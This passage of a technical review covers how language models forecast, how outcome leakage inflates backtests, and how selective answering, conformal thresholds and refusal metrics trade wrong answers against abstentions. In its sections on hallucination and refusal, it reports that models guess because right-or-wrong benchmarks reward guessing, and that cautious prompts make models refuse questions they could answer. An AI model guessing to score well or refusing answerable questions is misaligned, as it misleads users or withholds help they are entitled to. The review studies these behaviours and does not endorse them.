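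If the pattern is real, it differs from the one Ovadia and colleagues found in image classifiers. On unseen events, Opus seems to have moved its probabilities towards the average instead of staying confident. The average correlation between two Claude models' squared errors also rose from 0.53 on the earlier events to 0.75 on the later ones, as one would expect if the models all hedged in the same way.

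The researchers describe the later events as outside the training data of all four Claude models, but three of the models have stated cutoffs after the 30 June 2025 boundary. Sonnet 4.6's cutoff is January 2026, so about 42% of its "post-cutoff" questions resolved before its training data ended, though this gave it no visible advantage over Sonnet 4.5. For Opus 4.6, only about 3% of the later questions are affected.

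The models showed some signs of remembering events from the earlier period. The researchers used the amount of money bet on each question to measure how prominent the event was. For the earlier events, Sonnet 4.5's Brier score was 0.026 better on the most prominent third of questions than on the least prominent third, but for the later events it was 0.019 worse. The other Claude models changed in the same direction. A model's training data is most likely to include later reports about prominent events, so an average over all questions can hide what the model remembers about them.

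### Forecasting with a dated archive

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) lets models look for recent information before forecasting, as most people do, without seeing the outcome. Its test, FABench, has 287 questions set as of 1 July 2026, such as whether British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the first estimate for the first quarter. Agents (models that can use tools over many steps) could search about 20 million news pages captured before that date, and web pages that another model had screened for later information.

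The table gives Brier skill with and without these tools, relative to a constant forecast of 62%, the share of questions that resolved yes. The last column shows how many pages the agent opened per question when it had both the archive and the web.

| Model | Skill without tools | Skill with archive and web | Pages opened per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.11 | 0.27 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.09 | 0.25 | 8.9 |
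| GPT-6 Sol | 0.08 | 0.24 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.04 | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

Without tools, the best of these models, released in September 2026, had about the same skill as the older Claude models did on Polymarket questions. The comparison is rough because the two question sets differ, but it doesn't suggest that newer models forecast much better from memory. Search helped all eight models, and those that opened more pages generally gained more.

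The more accurate models were not necessarily better calibrated. With both sources, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had similar Brier scores, but their ECEs were 0.110 and 0.058. With 287 questions in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of roughly 0.05 to 0.06 by chance, so Astra's ECE is not evidence of miscalibration. Search lowered ECE for seven of the eight models.

New evidence can correct models' tendency to assume that past patterns will continue. Models without tools put the probability that the Bank of Korea would hold its interest rate in July 2026 at 0.60 to 0.83, in line with a long run of earlier holds. With search, they found that the rate committee had split and that inflation was rising, and every model lowered its probability of a hold to 0.30 or less. The bank raised the rate. Across the benchmark, on average over the models, search changed forecasts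 from worse than a coin-flip forecast of 0.5 to better on 41 questions and from better to worse on 11. On another 76, forecasts were worse than a coin flip both with and without search.

Wang and colleagues compared the models with human forecasts by using the Polymarket price just before 1 July on 54 linked questions. Without search, every model had a worse Brier score than the market. With both sources, six of the eight scored close to the market and the best three scored slightly better. Brier scores don't measure calibration alone, and 54 questions are too few to compare calibration with any confidence. A market price also isn't the judgement of a trained forecaster, and Li and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which expert forecasters beat the frontier models of the time.

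Combining models can also improve forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 forecasters, each a model with a particular prompt and set of information, on ForecastBench, a benchmark of unresolved events. In 11 of 16 groups, a weighted average of two weaker forecasters matched or beat the strongest one. The weights came from questions that had already resolved, so someone forecasting in a new subject would first have to wait for some questions to resolve. Combining two Claude models with nearly identical errors would probably help less than combining models from different developers.

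### How leakage makes past events look well predicted

A test on past events is invalid if information about the outcomes reaches the model, a problem researchers call leakage. A small amount of leakage has a large effect. Suppose 60% of questions resolve yes, so always forecasting 60% gives a Brier score of 0.24. A model that scores 0.20 has a skill of 0.17, meaning its score is 17% lower than that baseline. If the model has read the outcome of one question in five and gives each of those outcomes a probability of 0.98, its Brier score falls to 0.16 and its skill doubles to 0.33, although its forecasting ability is the same.

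Outcomes can leak through training data, as with contaminated benchmarks, but search opens several more routes:

- A page with an old address may contain text that its publisher updated after the event.
- An old article may sit beside a list of current headlines.
- A search engine may rank a page highly because later events made it important.

Questions can also reveal the answer, since some benchmarks generate them from articles that report the outcome. Wang and colleagues cite one set in which more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer before editing. Another set kept only markets where earlier Reddit posts strongly supported the side that later won, which makes the evidence look more reliable than it was.

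*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on questions about scientific results with no search, ordinary search, and search with a date limit. A Claude Sonnet model answering yes-or-no questions about results published after its cutoff scored 0.57 without search, 0.67 with ordinary search and 0.58 with the date limit. The date limit removed nearly all the gain, so most of it probably came from finding the published results. For results published before the cutoff, the limit hardly mattered (0.70 against 0.68), presumably because the search could still find them.

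FABench has two safeguards against leaks of later information. Its archive holds only pages captured before 1 July 2026, and the model that screens web pages is given neither the question nor the answer. That model withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. The archive alone produced about four-fifths of the gain from the archive and the web combined, so leaked pages can't account for most of the gain.

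The choice of questions still carries some risk, because agents could see the outcomes when they wrote some of them. Live benchmarks such as ForecastBench avoid this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet, but researchers may have to wait weeks or months for a score.

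## Choosing when to answer and when to abstain

Each signal described so far gives an answer a confidence score, and an operator has to decide from that score whether to show the answer. In selective answering, a system shows an answer only when the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, for example by passing the question to a person.

### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, define both as averages. If *g*ᵢ is 1 when the system answers question *i* and 0 when it abstains, and *e*ᵢ is 1 when the model's answer is wrong, then over *n* questions

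coverage = (*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n*

risk = (*g*₁*e*₁ + … + *g*ₙ*e*ₙ)/(*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ)

A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage at every threshold, and researchers often report the area under it, where lower is better. At full coverage, risk is the model's error rate. A harder subject therefore produces a larger area even if confidence ranks the answers equally well.

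Coverage and risk mean little separately. A system that answers nothing makes no errors, and *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) argues that low coverage can't be judged a failure without also knowing the risk.

In the earlier two-subject example, the model gave each of its 100 answers in subjects A and B a confidence of 0.95 or 0.70. With a threshold of 0.9, the system shows only the answers at 0.95.

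| Questions | Coverage at threshold 0.9 (%) | Accuracy of shown answers (%) | Accuracy if all answers are shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject A | 80 | 95 | 90 |
| Subject B | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| Even mixture | 60 | 80 | 60 |

An operator who checks only the accuracy on the mixture will see 80% and may not notice that half of the shown answers in B are wrong. If users begin to ask nine questions about B for every one about A, accuracy falls to 58%, even though the model and the threshold haven't changed. Raising the threshold can't improve accuracy on B, because even the model's most confident answers there are right only half the time.

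### An early test on mixed questions

The best-known test of abstention on a mix of in-domain and out-of-domain questions uses a model that is now obsolete. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained BERT on SQuAD, where the model answers each question by picking out a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage. It answered 81% of new SQuAD questions correctly, but only between 18% and 48% of the questions in each of five other sets, which covered news, trivia, quiz-show clues, search queries and multi-step questions.

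Each test combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of the five other sets. To decide when to abstain, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. It was trained either on SQuAD alone or on an equal mixture of SQuAD and one of the four sets not used in the test. The results are averages over all 20 ways of choosing the second training set and the test set.

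| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy (%) | Coverage at 90% accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's highest probability | 48.2 | 21.1 |
| Same, with BERT also trained on the second set | 51.8 | 22.8 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7 | 26.7 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the second set | 56.1 | 29.4 |
| Perfect ranking | 74.9 | 66.6 |

The last row follows from BERT's 59.9% accuracy on the mixture. A perfect ranking puts every right answer first, so the system can show all of them and then add wrong answers until accuracy drops to 80%, at a coverage of 59.9/0.8 = 74.9%.

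Training the calibrator only on SQuAD gained 5.4 points over BERT's own probability, and adding the second set to its training data gained another 2.4. Kamath and colleagues gained a further 3.9 points by running BERT 30 times with random parts of the network switched off and giving the calibrator the averaged probabilities. The result was still 15 points short of a perfect ranking.

### Why a different unfamiliar domain helped

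When BERT's highest probability was 0.6, its answer was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but 45% of the time on the other datasets. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD learns to rely on that probability. If its training also includes other data, such as news questions, it learns that a probability of 0.6 can come with many more errors, and that the other features help identify when this happens.

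Passage length was one of the calibrator's clues, probably because it differs greatly between the sets. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 51.7%. This suggests that the calibrator was partly learning to recognise the kind of question, which may explain why similar sets helped each other most. For example, trivia and quiz-show questions, which both use web snippets as passages, helped each other. None of the other sets helped much with questions that require several steps.

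Subjects A and B show the same effect. The threshold of 0.9 gives 80% accuracy at 60% coverage. It shows 40 answers in B, half of them right, and withholds 20 in A, 70% of them right. A system that could tell the subjects apart would show all 100 answers in A first, then about 33 of the more confident answers in B, and reach 80% accuracy at 67% coverage. Within each subject, the original ranking was already as good as the confidence allowed.

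The calibrator's gains disappeared when Kamath and colleagues tested it on SQuAD alone or on one other dataset alone. This kind of calibrator is therefore most useful when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed.

The calibrator helped little with questions that have no answer. When the researchers used its confidence to find unanswerable questions in a later version of SQuAD, they scored 54.0%, against 48.9% for always choosing the more common label. Some of the calibrator's apparent mistakes were grading errors. For one pair of datasets, the researchers read confident answers that had been marked wrong and found that 62% were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the expected stretch of text.

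### Guarantees, and what shift does to them

A threshold that reached 80% accuracy on past questions may fall below that on later ones by chance alone. In its basic form, conformal prediction uses labelled questions to produce a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Suppose an operator has 99 labelled questions and scores the right answer to each, with higher scores for answers the model found less likely. For a new question, the method keeps every candidate answer whose score is no higher than the 90th smallest of the 99. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of 100 places in the ranking, so the method keeps the right answer with a probability of at least 0.9. Papers on the method call this probability "coverage", but it isn't the share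 of questions that a system answers.

The argument fails when new questions come from a different source than the labelled ones, because their right answers may tend to score higher. One remedy is to weight the labelled questions. If half of them are trivia and half are law, but law makes up 90% of new questions, each law question gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each trivia question a weight of 0.2. The operator has to know these proportions or estimate them from a sample of new questions. Weighting also assumes that the right answer to a question stays the same, which is untrue when the facts have changed since the labelling. Weighting cannot help with law questions if the labelled set contains none.

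Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, address the case in which nobody knows the new proportions. They train a classifier to estimate the probability λₖ that a question belongs to each known domain *k*. The threshold is then the smallest *q* for which

Σ λₖ*m*ₖ(*q*)/(*n*ₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where *n*ₖ is the number of labelled questions in the domain, *m*ₖ(*q*) is the number of those that score at most *q*, and α is the permitted error rate. If the classifier is certain of the domain, this is the ordinary rule applied to that domain alone. On photographs from 26 groups of objects in 100 random proportions, this method held to its 95% target, while the ordinary method fell short on some mixtures. Using the threshold of the hardest group was safe but much too cautious.

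Their test with a language model is the closest recent parallel to Kamath and colleagues' mixture. They had Llama 3 8B answer trivia from TriviaQA and mathematics problems from GSM8K, then mixed the two in varying proportions and tried to flag a chosen share of the wrong answers. One version of their method works without domain labels. For each new question, it uses only the most similar labelled questions and gives more weight to the closer ones. Averaged over the mixtures, both this version and the ordinary method flagged roughly the intended share, but the ordinary method's results varied much more from one mixture to another.

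The test is made easier by the fact that trivia and mathematics are simple to tell apart and both were in the labelled set. The version without domain labels also has no proof. For a question on Portuguese contract law, it would set the threshold using the most similar trivia or mathematics questions, and that threshold might be badly wrong.

### How many labelled questions a new threshold needs

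Operators usually want a limit on risk, the share of shown answers that are wrong, rather than a set of answers. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) sets such a limit using labelled questions. For a limit of 15%, each correct answer shown counts −0.15 and each wrong one +0.85, so the risk is within the limit when the total is 0 or less. The method starts with the most confident labelled answer and keeps lowering the confidence threshold as long as the running total, plus a small safety margin, stays at or below 0. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only as the number of labelled questions grows without limit.

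They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on conversational questions about a passage (CoQA) and multiple-choice medical questions (MedMCQA). They randomly divided the questions into labelled and test sets 100 times. The table gives the average coverage for the two models and how often the risk in the test set exceeded 15%.

| Labelled questions | CoQA, coverage (%) | CoQA, limit exceeded (%) | MedMCQA, coverage (%) | MedMCQA, limit exceeded (%) |
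|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30.8 | 26 | 42.1 | 20 |
| 250 | 37.2 | 21 | 49.7 | 16 |
| 500 | 41.8 | 17 | 54.3 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 13 | 58.7 | 8 |
| 1,500 | 48.0 | 12 | 60.2 | 8 |

These figures need some caution because it doesn't seem possible to get them from the published formula. With *n* labelled questions, the safety margin is 0.85/(*n* + 1), but the running total after the single most confident answer is at best −0.15/*n*. Their sum is above 0, so the rule would reject everything unless at least six answers tied for the highest confidence, which is unlikely with option probabilities. The code presumably differed from the formula.

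The comparison with simpler methods is still plausible. The obvious approach, taking the lowest threshold that keeps risk within 15% on the labelled questions, exceeded that limit in 61% to 72% of the divisions, because it tends to pick a threshold at which risk on those questions was unusually low by chance. Using a standard statistical upper bound on the risk (the Clopper-Pearson bound) exceeded the limit in at most 3% of the divisions, but its coverage was about seven points lower than that of Lin and Dong's method.

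A rough calculation gives similar numbers. Suppose the true risk at some threshold is 10% and the operator wants to be 95% sure that it is below 15%. The operator then needs roughly 150 labelled answers above the threshold, which means 300 questions if half of them pass. If the true risk is 12%, the same limit requires roughly 400 answers. For a limit of 5%, the operator needs at least 59 answers even if all of them are correct, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

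This fits Du and colleagues' result for languages, where 200 marked questions per language were enough to come close to the target on average.

Discovering that an old threshold has failed takes far fewer questions. In subject B, 25 marked questions would yield about ten answers at 0.95, of which about five would be wrong. If the model's accuracy there were 95%, the chance of five or more errors in ten would be less than one in ten thousand. An operator can therefore check a new subject in an afternoon, abstain on it if the check fails, and collect a few hundred marked answers later.

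There may also be no new threshold that works. When Lin and Dong asked for a risk of at most 5%, no threshold met the condition in 16% of the data splits on CoQA and 22% on MedMCQA. On specialist medical questions, She et al. similarly found that no threshold beat using retrieval every time. Lin and Dong leave distribution shift to future work, so their guarantee covers a new subject only after someone has labelled questions from it.

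### What a wrong answer costs

An operator can also choose a threshold from the cost of a mistake. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors propose that tests tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns on average

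*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above 0 exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 4 points at 0.8 and 9 points at 0.9. (For 0.75 the paper gives 2 points, but its formula gives 3.)

At *t* = 0.8, the model in the two-subject example should answer when its confidence is 0.95 and abstain when it is 0.70. In subject A, it earns 76 points for right answers and loses 16 for its four wrong ones, scoring 60. Answering everything would have scored 50. In subject B, it earns 20 points and loses 80, scoring −60, whereas abstaining on every question would have scored 0. The model follows the instruction equally well in both subjects, but the instruction helps only in subject A, where the model's confidence matches its accuracy.

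In practice, abstaining sometimes carries a penalty. Suppose a model gains 1 point for a correct answer, loses 4 for a wrong one, and loses half a point for passing the question to a person. It should then answer whenever *p* − 4(1 − *p*) is greater than −0.5, where *p* is the probability that its answer is correct. This lowers the threshold for answering from 0.8 to 0.7.

Fisch and colleagues suggest abstaining when a system's confidence is likely to be unreliable, even if its prediction is probably correct. For example, a system that predicts "no cancer" for a patient with a 30% risk of lung cancer will usually be right, but the doctor needs to know the 30%. The researchers use artificially distorted images to train the part of the system that decides whether to abstain. On image classification and lung-cancer risk, this reduced calibration error by 18% to 25% across levels of coverage,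 compared with the usual thresholds. They did not test language models, for which realistic distortions of a question would be harder to create.

### Does right-or-wrong grading cause guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also offers an explanation of why models guess. Some facts in the pretraining text, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the paper's theorem implies that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, provided it is calibrated in a weak sense that ordinary pretraining encourages.

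A model could avoid these errors by declining to answer, so hallucination isn't inevitable. According to the paper, it survives post-training because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will beat an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details.

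The proposed solution is to add the penalty rule to the main benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests, which developers can ignore. The instructions would state the threshold *t*. One model could then be the best at every threshold by adjusting its caution to *t*, and researchers could check whether it answers less often as *t* rises.

The argument about scoring is sound, but it shows only which strategy scores best on a test. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the co-author Santosh Vempala described the work as "entirely theoretical". The work doesn't measure how far developers train models towards these benchmarks, or whether different scoring would reduce false answers. Some models released under the current scoring still refuse many questions, as Llama 3.1 8B did in HalluLens.

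Training experiments support the argument more directly. Kang and colleagues' models and Tülu 3 both refused less when their training rewards gave them no incentive to refuse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that changing the reward for "I don't know" controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Developers could change these training rewards without waiting for new benchmarks.

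*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that the people who rate responses often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on their ratings would keep rewarding confidence even if every benchmark changed its scoring.

Kalai and his co-authors also acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is and leaves out partial answers, hedges and requests for clarification. Under a single penalty, an invented birthday loses as many points as an invented drug dose. They still prefer a single penalty to the present scoring because a penalty that reflected real harm would differ for every use.

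### Whether models refuse the right questions

Comparing models by how they trade wrong answers for refusals requires a penalty, and the choice of penalty affects the ranking. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right when it must answer them all. When it may refuse, it refuses 50, gets 40 right and gets 10 wrong. The table shows five ways to score the two sets of responses.

| Score | Must answer | May refuse | Worth answering if the chance of being right is above |
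|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all questions | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 |
| F-score, used by SimpleQA | 0.50 | 0.53 | Half the current score |
| Accuracy minus 0.2 for each attempt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.2 |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 0 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Right answers minus 4 × wrong answers | −1.50 | 0 | 0.8 |

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. It rewards some caution, but a model with a score of 0.40 still gains by answering whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. An index that subtracts a point for each wrong answer rewards much more caution.

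All of these scores mix up how much a model knows, how willing it is to answer and how well it picks the questions to refuse. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) isolate the last of these with the Refusal Index, the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. To avoid running each question many times, they ask the questions once with refusal allowed, then repeat only the refused ones and require an answer.

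This gives four counts: refused and wrong, refused and right, answered and wrong, answered and right. In the example above, they are 40, 10, 10 and 40. As in Moran and Whiting's study, the researchers assume that a continuous scale lies behind each yes-or-no outcome and find the correlation ρ between the scales that best fits the counts. The Refusal Index is then

(6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2),

which is 0.80 for the example. It would be 0 if the model refused questions at random.

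Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on SimpleQA, several of them with four prompts that encouraged different degrees of caution. More cautious prompts made the models refuse more and raised accuracy on the questions they answered, but the Refusal Index changed little, with an average relative variation of 9% between prompts, compared with 22% for the F-score. Telling a model to be careful therefore mostly makes it refuse more, without making it much better at choosing what to refuse. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found in a small test of 50 questions that an instruction to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from answering when they lacked evidence, but both then refused 10% of the questions they could have answered.

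A model's accuracy on SimpleQA explained only about a quarter of the variation in the index. The developer seemed to matter more than size or accuracy. The Claude models and most of the Qwen models did better than their accuracy predicted, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models did worse. The developers' training methods may explain this, but the comparison can't show which part of training is responsible.

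For five open models, the index averaged 0.48 on questions from Wikipedia, but 0.24 when a test also included self-contradictory contexts and 0.32 when it included contexts that lacked the answer. Pan and colleagues also found that the index ranked models only moderately consistently across tests, with an agreement score of 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The F-score's agreement was 0.90, but most of its consistency came from differences in accuracy and refusal rate.

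Like AUROC, the Refusal Index does not measure how often a model refuses. A model with a high index may still refuse too rarely for medical use, so an operator also needs a score with a penalty that suits the task.

The models in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, so the rankings may not hold for 2026 models. The 2026 models in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* were highly confident in most of their wrong answers when the evidence was hard to find, so a threshold on stated confidence would have given little protection.
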